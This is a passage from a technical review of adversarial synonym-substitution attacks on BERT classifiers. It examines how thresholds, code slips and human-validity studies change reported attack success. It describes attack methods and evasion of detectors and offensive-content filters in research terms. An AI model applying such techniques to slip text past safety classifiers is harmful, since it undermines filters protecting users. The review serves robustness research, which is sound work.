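To choose values for K and ρ, Li, Xu and colleagues ran five greedy attacks on BERT classifiers: TextFooler, PWWS, TextBugger, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug. On AG News they held ρ at 0.3 and raised K from 10 to 70 candidates. Accuracy after the attack fell by less and less as K rose, with minimal further decline beyond 50. They fixed K at 50 for both AG News and IMDB.

They varied ρ, the maximum share of words the attack may change, in the same way, from 0.1 to 0.5 on AG News and from 0.02 to 0.14 on IMDB. They settled on 0.3 for AG News and 0.1 for IMDB. The IMDB value is lower because its reviews are much longer, averaging 208 words compared with 44 for AG News items. The attack may still change more words on IMDB, about 20 in an average review compared with 13 in an average AG News item.

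This procedure finds the point at which more freedom stops helping the attacker. That is a sensible way to avoid handicapping an attack, but it doesn't show whether the fiftieth candidate is still a synonym. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a larger K produces worse texts. They also explain the cap on ρ partly by the difficulty of defending a model against an attack that may rewrite everything. That reason concerns the benchmark's usefulness and has little to do with meaning.

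The evidence on how K affects quality is mixed. Li, Ma and colleagues also found that BERT-Attack succeeds more often with a larger K, meaning more candidates, but the USE similarity of its texts dropped by less than 2%. They concluded that the additional candidates were all reasonable. That conclusion depends on bad replacements lowering USE similarity noticeably, which is doubtful when most of the words stay the same.

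A common K also changes some of the attacks. Li, Xu and colleagues say that in these runs PWWS, TextFooler and TextBugger all drew candidates from the K nearest neighbours among GloVe embeddings, which are widely used word vectors that have not been adjusted to push antonyms apart. For their later tests of defences, they say the attackers' synonyms came from counter-fitted embeddings. Without WordNet, PWWS keeps only its search method, so its results under these limits are not comparable with those in the previous section.

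Li, Xu and colleagues set the two remaining limits, ε and Q, to 0.84 and K × L. An attack may therefore make up to 2,200 queries on an average AG News item and 10,400 on an average IMDB review. A greedy attack like TextFooler will hardly ever reach this cap. Against the undefended BERT model, it averaged 317 queries on AG News and 488 on IMDB. The cap does affect population-based searches, and they left out the genetic and particle-swarm attacks because these were slow and did poorly within the limit.

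TextFooler's weaker result on IMDB in the TCAB collection is probably due in part to the collection's 500-query limit, since the attack averaged more than a thousand queries per review in Jin and colleagues' tests.

The four limits together restrained TextFooler only slightly on AG News. It still reduced the undefended BERT model's accuracy from 94.5% to 19.1%, a success rate of 79.6%. The values of K and ε were close to TextFooler's own, so the main new restriction was the 30% cap on changed words. Even without that cap, TextFooler changes only about 22% of the words in an average item.

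### What a similarity threshold leaves open

Of the four limits, ε is the hardest to compare between papers, because the same number can describe several different rules. One reason is the way of measuring similarity, which depends on the angle θ between the two texts' USE vectors. Cosine similarity is cos θ. Angular similarity is

1 − θ/π

with the angle in radians. TextFooler's threshold is an angular similarity of 0.841. To convert it, solve for the angle and take the cosine:

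θ = (1 − 0.841) × π ≈ 0.5 radians (about 29°)

cos 0.5 ≈ 0.878

So 0.841 and 0.878 are the same limit, as Hauser and colleagues note. The value 0.841 comes from a slip in TextFooler's code, which scores similarity as 1 − θ, without dividing θ by π, and requires a score of at least 0.5. When a user asked about the formula on GitHub, the answer was that it had been borrowed from USE's official code. TextAttack's developers treated the missing π as an oversight and restored it, which turned 0.5 into 1 − 0.5/π, or 0.841. TextFooler's sentence threshold can therefore appear as 0.5, 0.841 or 0.878.

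For BAE, the same correction produced a new rule. BAE's paper gives a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8, which allows an angle of 37°. But its code builds on TextFooler's, and with the formula 1 − θ a threshold of 0.8 allows only 0.2 radians, which is about 11°, or a cosine of 0.980. TextAttack corrected the threshold to 1 − 0.2/π = 0.936 but then applied it to the cosine, which allows an angle of about 21°. BERT's 81% accuracy under BAE on AG News was measured with this third rule, which is stricter than the one in the paper and, if the original code did use TextFooler's formula, looser than the one that produced the paper's results.

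The benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues has a milder form of the problem. They take their threshold of 0.84 from TextFooler, where it applies to angular similarity, but describe their measure as cosine similarity. As a cosine, 0.84 allows angles of up to 33° instead of 29°.

TextFooler's threshold for word similarity also differs between paper and code. Jin and colleagues write that a candidate word's embedding must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word's. TextAttack uses 0.5 because, according to a comment in its source code, an analysis of the released program and some test results both pointed to that value. Later studies, including those by Hauser and colleagues and by Morris and colleagues, describe TextFooler with 0.5. An attack rebuilt from the paper alone would therefore be stricter than the version others were using.

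Attacks also differ in how much of the text they compare. TextFooler and BAE compute sentence similarity on a 15-word window around the latest replacement, while TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack uses the whole text. One changed word affects the vector of a 15-word passage more than that of a 200-word review, so a window makes the same threshold stricter for a single replacement. Over many replacements, a window can make the threshold looser, because each check leaves out changes more than about seven words away and no check covers all the changes together.

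If the similarity check compares windows of words, the benchmark also needs a rule for texts shorter than the window. In TextAttack's versions of TextFooler and BAE, a text shorter than 15 words skips the check. According to an email from a BAE author that TextAttack quotes, BAE's original code instead lowered the similarity threshold to 0.1 for such texts, which accepts nearly everything. Sentences in MR average 20 words, so some skip the check, and the sentences that TextFooler changes in SNLI and MNLI average only 8 and 11 words.

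This may explain a result in the TextFooler paper. When Jin and colleagues turned off the similarity check, BERT's accuracy after the attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR, but only from 4.0% to 3.6% on SNLI. They noticed that similarity scores also hardly changed on the entailment datasets, and suggested that USE is less sensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences. If their code treated short texts as BAE's did, the check was barely active on those datasets even when it was turned on.

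### How small changes add up

The choice of which text to compare each new text with has the largest measured effect of any setting. TextAttack's version of TextFooler, following the original program, compares each new text with the version just before it and never with the original text. Jin and colleagues describe this step inconsistently, because their prose refers to the similarity between the original text and the altered one, but the corresponding line of their pseudocode uses the current altered text in place of the original.

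A made-up case shows why it matters. Suppose TextFooler replaces three words in a news item, and each replacement turns the sentence vector by 0.4 radians. The limit is 0.5, so every step passes, with a cosine similarity of 0.921 to the version before. If all three steps turn the vector in the same direction, the final text is 1.2 radians from the original, and their cosine similarity is only 0.362. In general, after n replacements the similarity to the original can fall as low as

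cos(0.5 × n)

for n up to six. That is 0.540 after two replacements and 0.071 after three, although the nominal threshold is 0.878 throughout. Real replacements rarely all push in one direction, so this is the worst case the rule permits and not a typical result. But TextFooler changed 22% of the words in an average AG News item, which is nine or ten separate steps.

Hauser and colleagues measured the effect. They kept both of TextFooler's thresholds, 0.5 for words and 0.878 for sentences, and made the sentence check compare every new text with the original. On AG News, the success rate against their BERT model fell from 85.0% to 25.0%. On Yelp it fell from 90.5% to 49.2%. With the models' clean accuracies, that means accuracy after the attack rose from 14% to 71% on AG News and from 9% to 49% on Yelp. (The difference is due to the comparison text alone only if the window stayed at 15 words.)

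Removing the sentence check completely raised the success rate only to 88.8% on AG News and 91.4% on Yelp, so TextFooler's check in its original form was stopping fewer than 4% of attacks.

We would expect a smaller fall on Yelp if it comes from accumulated changes. When the first replacement flips the prediction, the previous version is the original, so checking against either gives the same result. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training data, 26% of successful attacks on Yelp changed only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News. The attack also changed a smaller share of words on Yelp (16%) than on AG News (24%).

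BAE's original code had the same weakness. In the email quoted in TextAttack, the author suggested comparing with the original text instead, and TextAttack's version of BAE does so. In TextAttack, therefore, only TextFooler's similarity to the original can drift, which is another reason the two attacks give such different results on AG News.

These settings may also explain why, in the benchmark figures, TextFooler succeeded on 79.6% of AG News texts with Li, Xu and colleagues' threshold of 0.84, but on 25.0% with Hauser and colleagues' 0.878. The thresholds differ by four degrees in angle, which seems too little to explain a gap of 55 percentage points. More probably, the two checks differed in the window, the comparison text or the kind of similarity. TextAttack lets the user choose each of these separately from the threshold, so readers can't determine them from a paper that reports only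 ε.

### Tightening the thresholds

After stopping the drift, Hauser and colleagues tightened TextFooler's thresholds further. The table shows the attack's success rates against the same two BERT models, with accuracy after the attack in brackets. All sentence thresholds are cosine similarities.

| Word threshold | Sentence threshold | Compared with | AG News (%) | Yelp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
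| 0.5 | none | – | 88.8 (10.6) | 91.4 (8.4) |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | previous version | 85.0 (14.2) | 90.5 (9.3) |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | original | 25.0 (71.0) | 49.2 (49.4) |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | original | 22.5 (73.3) | 42.6 (55.9) |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | original | 11.6 (83.6) | 25.2 (72.8) |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | original | 7.5 (87.5) | 11.1 (86.5) |

One BERT model thus scores from about 11% to 87% on AG News under a single attack, with the same search method and the same source of candidates. This range is wider than the gap between 12.5% and 81% at the start of this report. Both thresholds contribute to it. With the word threshold at 0.7, raising the sentence threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 cuts the success rate roughly in half on AG News and by about two fifths on Yelp. Then raising the word threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 removes another third of the successes on AG News and more than half on Yelp.

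The effect of a word threshold also depends on where an attack gets its candidates. Hauser and colleagues added TextFooler's word threshold of 0.5 to the other three attacks, with the large effect on AG News described earlier. On Yelp, it cut BERT-Attack's success rate from 93.5% to 49.5% and PWWS's from 92.2% to 33.3%. BAE's success rate fell to 0.4% on Yelp and 0.3% on AG News. TextFooler draws its candidates from the same embeddings that define the threshold, so many of them pass. With the threshold added, few words qualify as BAE candidates, because they must be among BERT's top predictions, be close to the original word in those embeddings, and barely change the sentence's USE encoding.

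Morris and colleagues had gone further a year earlier with TFAdjusted, which combines TextFooler's search with the strict constraints from their comparison of search methods. They set these constraints with the help of human ratings. A replacement must have a word similarity of at least 0.9, and the altered text must have a sentence similarity of at least 0.98. A grammar checker, LanguageTool, rejects any replacement that introduces an error. The 0.98 threshold applies to scores from a different encoder, a BERT model trained to judge sentence similarity, so it isn't directly comparable to TextFooler's 0.878.

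They tested TFAdjusted on BERT classifiers for five datasets, and then repeated the attack with one constraint removed at a time. These are the success rates in percent:

| Constraints | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| TFAdjusted, all three | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Without the grammar checker | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
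| Without the sentence threshold | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 |
| Without the word threshold | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 | 69.8 | 82.7 |

The stricter rules lowered the success rate by 71 to 88 percentage points. The first row is an imperfect baseline because its figures for IMDB, Yelp and MR are identical to those that follow from Jin and colleagues' paper, while Morris and colleagues' own run on MR gave 91.1%. However, a discrepancy of a few points is small compared with the fall. A larger run on MR showed a similar drop. From 9,595 training sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial texts and TFAdjusted produced 825.

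The word threshold matters most. Removing it raises the success rate by 42 to 73 points, compared with 18 to 31 points for the sentence threshold and less than two for the grammar checker. This fits Berger and colleagues' finding that most words have no permitted replacement at a similarity threshold of 0.9. The grammar checker has little effect because the two thresholds have already removed most candidates, including most of the ungrammatical ones, so its small effect doesn't show that TextFooler's replacements are usually grammatical.

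More surprising is how little a sentence threshold of 0.98 does by itself. On IMDB, the attack without a word threshold succeeded 87.1% of the time, slightly more often than the original TextFooler. Length is probably part of the reason, since one changed word hardly moves the vector of a review of more than 200 words. Among the three sentiment datasets, the success rate without the word threshold rises with the length of the texts, from 52.9% on MR to 74.6% on Yelp and 87.1% on IMDB. (The entailment datasets, with short sentences and high success rates, don't fit this pattern.)

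Hauser and colleagues, by contrast, found that a sentence threshold of only 0.878, with a lenient word threshold of 0.5, cut TextFooler's success on AG News to 25%. The two studies used different encoders, and Hauser and colleagues used shorter texts, namely AG News items and Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. A sentence threshold that works well on news items may have almost no effect on full-length film reviews. Word thresholds do not have this problem, because they apply to a pair of words regardless of the length of the surrounding text.

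### Valid changes that strict thresholds discard

TFAdjusted's strict thresholds can exclude valid replacements, so its results do not establish BERT's true robustness or justify dismissing the older ones. Hauser and colleagues object to thresholds this strict, although they share the view that BERT is more robust than its reputation suggests. Morris and colleagues set the thresholds where raters agreed on average that a change preserved the meaning, but raters also accepted some replacements with lower similarity scores. Suppose that raters accept 30 of 100 word pairs with a similarity of about 0.8. The average rating is too low, so the threshold is set above 0.8, which excludes the 30 good replacements along with the 70 bad ones.

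Ten randomly chosen attacks on MR sentences, which Morris and colleagues print in full, show that strict rules exclude bad replacements but can also exclude reasonable ones. TextFooler succeeded on nine of the ten and TFAdjusted, which applies the strict rules, on one. Most of the eight attacks that TFAdjusted lost relied on poor replacements. One changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and another changed a "story powerful enough" to leave the screen sizzling to a "story pompous enough". But in a review saying that a film "could be a passable date film", TextFooler changed "passable" to "presentable", and BERT's prediction went from negative, with 99.1% confidence, to positive, with 86.6%. Many readers would accept that replacement, but under the strict rules it counts as a failed attack.

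Strict thresholds therefore make a model look more robust to valid changes than it is, while loose ones make it look less robust. Hauser and colleagues compromised with word thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 and sentence thresholds of 0.85 and 0.90, which they still considered fairly lenient. Attack success rates ranged from 7.5% to 42.6%. That range is wide, but it is a better guide to BERT's weakness than either 85% or 5%. No threshold on these scores can separate "presentable" from bad replacements with the same score.

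The right limits also depend on the attacker's goal. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who disguises a plagiarised paper to get it past a detector. The paper has to remain grammatical, or a reader will notice. If readers care only about the content, an attacker can make grammatical errors freely, and a test with a grammar checker would exclude texts that this attacker would use. Morris and colleagues therefore do not present their thresholds as best for every situation. TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends that researchers derive thresholds from human evaluation. By that standard, the widely used values of 0.841 for TextFooler, 0.936 for BAE and 0.2 for BERT-Attack have little support, because the first two result from a missing π and the third was a guess at a fair compromise.

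## Whether the altered texts still mean the same

An attack counts as successful when the model's prediction changes, but the model has made a mistake only if the right answer has stayed the same. Morris and colleagues give an example where it probably has not. TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction went from positive to negative, as most people's would.

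A replacement that looks harmless can change the right answer. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the premise is "a kid with red hat is running", and the hypothesis "a kid is running" follows from it. If an attack replaces "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis, it no longer follows, because the kid may be a boy, so the right answer becomes "neutral". A model that answers "neutral" is correct, but the attack counts as a success. Every such case makes the model look less robust than it is. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) pointed out the problem early and found that few attacks accounted for it.

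An altered text can keep its correct label even when its meaning changes. For example, a review can lose its main compliment and still be positive. The reverse is rarer, but Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, for which changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves a passage's meaning but changes its correct label. Studies in which people judge labels reach very different results from studies in which people judge meaning, even for the same attack.

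### How the question affects the answer

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler's output on 100 altered sentences from MR and 100 from SNLI, with two native English speakers for each task. The labels people gave to the altered sentences agreed with those they gave to the originals 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. The judges also decided whether each altered sentence was similar to the original, ambiguous or dissimilar. With these answers scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, the averages were 0.91 and 0.86, and Jin and colleagues concluded that people see little difference between the two versions. (The MR sentences came from attacks on a recurrent network, and only the SNLI sentences from attacks on BERT.)

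Morris and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them the original and altered passages with the differences highlighted. The workers rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 meaning "not sure". For each attack method and dataset, ten workers rated each of 100 altered passages that had fooled the model. TextFooler's passages, made against BERT, averaged 3.28, and those of the genetic attack, made against a recurrent network, averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues proposed 4 ("agree") as the minimum for attacks presented as preserving meaning.

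On MR alone, TextFooler averaged 3.37, or 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.91 in the earlier study of the same attack and dataset. The victim models, the judges and the answer options also differed, but Morris and colleagues attributed much of the gap to the word "similar". Two sentences that share most of their words look similar even if one changed word reverses the meaning. Mechanical Turk's ready-made form for this task has the same flaw, with ratings from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar".

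Even asking people about meaning can produce misleading answers. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence, apparently because both words fit the same place in it. The researchers then added a note that fitting the context was not enough, and rejected workers who gave strange answers to test pairs such as "help" and "hindrance".

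No one in these studies asked the same people both questions about the same texts, so how much the wording affects the answers is unknown. Judgments also vary a lot between people. In the study by Morris and colleagues, on average only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer for a text.

Hauser and colleagues tested single replacements instead of whole texts because they thought people comparing two long passages would overlook details. For each of four attacks, they collected 100 pairs of words and another 100 replacements shown inside an 11-word fragment of the text. Ten workers rated each pair and five rated each fragment, from 1 (strongly disagree that the meaning is preserved) to 7 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings and the share of replacements that averaged at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

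| Attack | Word pair: average | Word pair: accepted (%) | In context: average | In context: accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22 | 3.47 | 24 |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21 | 2.70 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4 | 2.55 | 7 |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0 | 1.85 | 3 |

Every average is below the neutral score of 4. BAE has the lowest average even though it had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four, which is further evidence that a high USE score does not guarantee the same meaning.

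### From single replacements to whole attacks

Most attacks replace several words. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every one of its replacements is valid, and they estimate the share of successful attacks that meet this standard as

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that replace exactly i words, q is the share of single replacements that people accept, and the sum runs over all values of i. For TextFooler, with q = 0.24, an attack that replaces one word has a 24% chance of being valid. With two words the chance is 5.8%, with three it is 1.4%, and with nine, a typical number for an AG News item, it is about three in a million. Averaged over the attacks that the four programs actually produced, the estimate is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

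We can check the order of magnitude on AG News, where 11% of TextFooler's successful attacks changed only one or two words. Even if all of those had changed just one word and all the others exactly three, the formula would give 0.11 × 0.24 + 0.89 × 0.014, or about 3.9%.

Raising q to the power i treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that each replacement affects the next, but argue that the estimate is still generous to the attacks, for two reasons. First, all the attacks except PWWS choose the final replacement for its high sentence similarity, so it tends to be milder than the rest. This makes the chances of being valid uneven, and uneven chances have a smaller product than equal ones with the same average. Two replacements with a 24% chance each are both valid 5.8% of the time, but with chances of 8% and 40% the figure is 3.2%. Second, they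 expect people to be less willing to say that a text keeps its meaning when it contains several changes, even if each change is acceptable alone.

The share of TextFooler's successes that are valid could be higher than the estimated 4%. In an attack that changes one word, that word is also the final replacement, so it should be better than average, and one-word attacks contribute most of the 4%. Good replacements may also cluster, since some texts may need only mild changes while others need nonsensical ones. In the extreme case, where each text's replacements are all good or all bad and every text needs the same number, 24% of the successes would be valid. The true share is probably much closer to 4% than to 24%, because most attacks change many words.

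The standard is also very strict for long texts. If people accepted 90% of an attack's replacements, a text with nine replacements would still pass less than 40% of the time. And ratings of "the change preserves the meaning" don't establish whether a story labeled as sports still belongs in that category.

### Accuracy after removing invalid attacks

If v is the share of successful attacks that are valid, c the clean accuracy and s the attack success rate, a validity-adjusted accuracy is

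c × (1 − s × v)

In a sample of 1,000 AG News items, Hauser and colleagues' BERT model classified 946 correctly, and TextFooler flipped 804 of those. With v = 0.04, only about 32 of the flips were valid. The adjustment counts the other 772 as attacks that BERT withstood, which raises its accuracy under attack from 14% to about 91%, or 0.946 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.04).

This overstates BERT's robustness, because the calculation shows only that the altered version TextFooler returned was a bad one. TextFooler stops at the first flip and discards any other candidates that would also have flipped the prediction, even if one of them was a better synonym. At earlier positions, it does not favor a good synonym over a poor one that passes the same checks. A search that rejected the poor word would have tried other candidates and positions, and might have found a valid alteration of the same text.

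Morris and colleagues give an example of this from MR. A lukewarm review credits a film with "some clever bits". TextFooler changed "bits" to "smithereens", and BERT's prediction went from negative to positive. Filtering the results afterwards would discard this change and count BERT's answer as correct. But under TFAdjusted's stricter rules, the same search changed "bits" to "traits", a much more sensible replacement, and the prediction still went from negative to positive.

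Filtering after the attack leaves TextFooler with successes on about 3.4% of the AG News items it attacked. When Hauser and colleagues instead tightened the rules during the search, it succeeded on 7.5% to 25%, depending on the thresholds. Not all of those texts were valid, so the true success rate could still be low, but many items had alternatives that the original search never reached. So if the 4% estimate is right, 91% is an upper limit on BERT's accuracy against valid alterations.

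### Why similarity scores let bad replacements through

Attacks already include automatic checks on meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examines both the attacks' candidate substitutions and the checks meant to remove the bad ones.

PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS merges the lists. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and "commend" is a synonym. "Urge" and "advocate" are synonyms in another sense, as in a travel agent recommending that people stay at home. PWWS treats all three as equally suitable. Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier for AG News, which had replaced 26,600 words. Only 5,398 of the replacements, about 20%, were synonyms in the intended sense. About 75% belonged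 to a different sense, and most of the rest were other forms of the same word. An automatic tool identified the intended senses and must have made some mistakes, but the result fits the human ratings well. PWWS's replacements scored about as well as TextFooler's when people rated isolated word pairs, and much worse once people saw the context.

The other sources of candidates contain even fewer synonyms by this measure. Among the 30 nearest counter-fitted embeddings of a word that TextFooler had replaced, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong one. For about 27, WordNet records no relation to the original word. BERT's predictions were even worse. The measure probably understates the quality of the candidates, because a suitable replacement may not appear in WordNet's list, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate the unlisted words. Hauser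 and colleagues' raters accepted 24% of the replacements that TextFooler made after its filters and search had narrowed the candidates.

To test the filters, Chiang and Lee took news items that TextFooler had attacked and replaced one to ten of the words it had changed with words of a single type, such as synonyms, antonyms or random words. They then measured the USE similarity to the original over a 15-word window, as TextFooler does. The scores for antonyms closely followed those for synonyms. Even with random common words, similarity stayed roughly above 0.80, close to the thresholds that many attacks use, because the score mostly reflects the fact that the two passages share nearly all their words.

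Jin and colleagues found that the share of words changed accounted for 94% of the variation in average USE similarity across their classification experiments, which supports this explanation. They took this as a sign that both are useful measures of how much a text has changed. It also suggests that the similarity score adds little information beyond the share of words changed.

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes testing such constraints by attacking them directly. As Chiang and Lee describe it, the attack replaces words with antonyms while keeping the encoder's similarity score as high as possible.

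Word vectors fail in different ways. Chiang and Lee scored how well the similarity of counter-fitted embeddings separates right-sense synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.98 against antonyms but only 0.63 against wrong-sense synonyms, because a word has the same vector whatever it means in a given sentence. It was 0.43, worse than guessing, against other forms of the same word, so a stricter word threshold favours changes such as "recommend" to "recommends" over real synonyms. Morris and colleagues illustrate their strict attack with a change of this kind, from "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", which flips BERT's prediction from negative to positive.

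LanguageTool, the grammar checker used in TFAdjusted, often misses these changes. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per item.

Despite these failures, the scores can raise the average quality of an attack's output. Hauser and colleagues found that people were much more likely to accept a replacement when its word similarity or USE similarity was high.

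### Labels survive more often than meanings

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), the largest human study of these attacks, surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. The attacks targeted sentiment classifiers for IMDB, Yelp and MR, built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Participants first labelled each text as positive or negative without seeing the original. Later they saw the original and altered texts in pairs and rated whether the altered version preserved the meaning, from 1 ("No") to 4 ("Yes").

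People gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts, compared with 88.8% of the unaltered ones. But they rated how well the altered texts preserved the original meaning at only 2.11 out of 4, where 2 means "Somehow". Many altered texts therefore kept their label but lost part of their meaning.

The next table gives Dyrmishi and colleagues' results for four attacks. The last two columns use the formula for adjusted accuracy, with their label figures for v (the share of texts that keep their label) and Hauser and colleagues' success rates on Yelp.

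| Attack | Original label kept (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Yelp accuracy, unadjusted (%) | Yelp accuracy, adjusted for labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 2.47 | 9.3 | 21.7 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 2.09 | 7.6 | 30.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 2.07 | 6.4 | 32.6 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 1.70 | 66.7 | 80.3 |

The adjusted figures are rough because they combine two studies with different models and texts, but they still show how much the result depends on the definition of a valid attack. BERT's accuracy against TextFooler on Yelp is about 22% if an altered review only has to keep its label, and about 94% if every replacement has to preserve the meaning and 4% of successes qualify. Even 22% is probably too high, because the search might have found other valid texts, and because people disagreed with the dataset's label on 11% of the unaltered reviews. The disagreement rate on TextFooler's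 altered reviews did not differ from that by a statistically significant amount.

The adjustment also changes which of the four attacks is strongest on Yelp, from BERT-Attack to TextFooler. People gave BAE's altered texts the original label only slightly more than half the time, so nearly half of its successes may not be model errors.

Attacks that changed more words preserved less of the meaning and made the text less clear, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the number of changes and whether people still gave the text its original label. If that holds more widely, capping the share of words changed does little to preserve labels.

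These results weaken the claim that TextFooler's success is poor evidence of a weakness in BERT. Most of its altered reviews are clumsy and many have lost part of their meaning, but people can usually still tell whether they are positive or negative, while the classifier mislabels them. A successful attack is weaker evidence against BERT when the correct label depends on exact meaning, as in entailment, or when the attack is BAE.

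### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use large language models instead. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, had GPT-4o label texts that five attacks had altered to fool BERT. These attacks use only BERT's predicted label, not its confidence scores. Depending on the attack, GPT-4o gave the original label to between 60.6% and 66.2% of the altered film-review sentences (MR) and between 73.2% and 87.4% of the altered news items (AG News). Its accuracy on the unaltered texts was 91.5% for MR and 89.4% for AG News. The best attack kept the topic of a news item about as recognisable as in the original, but all five were worse at preserving the sentiment of the short film reviews, where one word can carry it.

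Ten volunteers labelled a smaller set of 50 altered texts per attack and gave the original label to between 62.8% and 70.4% of the MR sentences. The volunteers and GPT-4o agreed on which attack kept the label most often and which least often, on both MR and IMDB. This agreement is encouraging but indirect, because the volunteers' texts came from attack runs with a larger query budget than the runs that produced GPT-4o's texts.

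A judge of this kind may also share the victim model's weakness. When Guo and colleagues attacked a GPT-4o model instead of BERT, they fooled it on 72% of the MR sentences. If GPT-4o disagrees with an altered text's original label, the correct label may have changed, or GPT-4o may have made the same kind of mistake as BERT. For the related task of deciding whether a chatbot's output is harmful, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that automated judges greatly overestimate attack success compared with human labels.

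Judging meaning is harder than judging labels, even for people. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) checked its language-model judges against two human annotators on 150 examples. The annotators agreed less on whether texts were equivalent (Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect) than on whether an answer contained a hallucination (0.79). A model that matched one annotator perfectly would still often disagree with the other, so a better judge cannot remove all the uncertainty from a validity figure.

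### Whether an attack has to go unnoticed

Many papers also require that readers not notice the alteration. Most attacks do badly by that standard. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study suspected computer alteration in 60.3% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Morris and colleagues report that judges correctly classified 69.2% of a mixture of original and TextFooler-altered MR sentences. The judges identified 81.4% of the originals but only 57% of the altered sentences, so they missed alterations more often than the overall accuracy suggests.

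Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, question whether changes to a text need to go unnoticed. They argue that security research should use security tasks and start from what real attackers want. Someone trying to get an insult past a filter for offensive content needs the target to understand it, but odd spelling or clumsy sentences don't matter. Chen and colleagues released a collection of security datasets, Advbench, and a simple attack based on hand-written rules, which they consider closer to real practice than the elaborate searches in most papers. Morris and colleagues accept a similar exception for pirated documents, because people who download them know the file was altered to get past a detector and don't mind as long as they can read it.

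Dyrmishi and colleagues consider attackers who must fool people as well as software. A phishing email with strange vocabulary may pass the spam filter but fail to fool its reader, and a fake review that looks machine-made is unlikely to persuade anyone. They conclude that attacks succeed less often in practice than tests on the model alone suggest, but add that the right criteria depend on the application.

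The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different attackers. The insult has to stay offensive but can look altered, while the phishing email has to look genuine but can use any wording that gets the reader to click. The 4% estimate applies a stricter standard than either attacker needs, since it requires the altered text to keep the full meaning of the original. That standard suits a different question, which is whether BERT treats paraphrases alike.

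## Differences in datasets, samples and trained models

Two laboratories can run the same attack under the same limits and still report different robustness figures for BERT, because they attack different texts and different fine-tuned copies of the model. Part of the difference comes from chance in sampling the test texts. Simple arithmetic shows how large that part can be, but the rest is harder to estimate.

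### Text length

A longer text gives an attack more words to change. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler replaced about three words in an average MR sentence (20 words), nine or ten in an AG News item (43 words) and 13 in an IMDB review (215 words). The review took more replacements but far fewer relative to its length. Li, Ma and colleagues saw the same pattern with BERT-Attack, which needed only a handful of replacements to mislead BERT on reviews. They suggest that BERT, unlike human readers, bases its prediction on a few words when the text is long.

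The benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues fits that explanation. TextFooler reduced the accuracy of their undefended BERT to 19.1% on AG News and 10.3% on IMDB, even though the benchmark allowed a smaller share of words to be changed on IMDB. That limit still allows about 20 changes in an average review, which is plenty if a few words determine the prediction.

But AG News and IMDB differ in more than length, so Yelp offers a fairer comparison. Jin and colleagues used Yelp reviews averaging 152 words, while Hauser and colleagues kept only reviews of fewer than 80 words, a choice they mention in a footnote. TextFooler succeeded on 93.2% of the first set and 90.5% of the second, so length made little difference when the attack could change any number of words.

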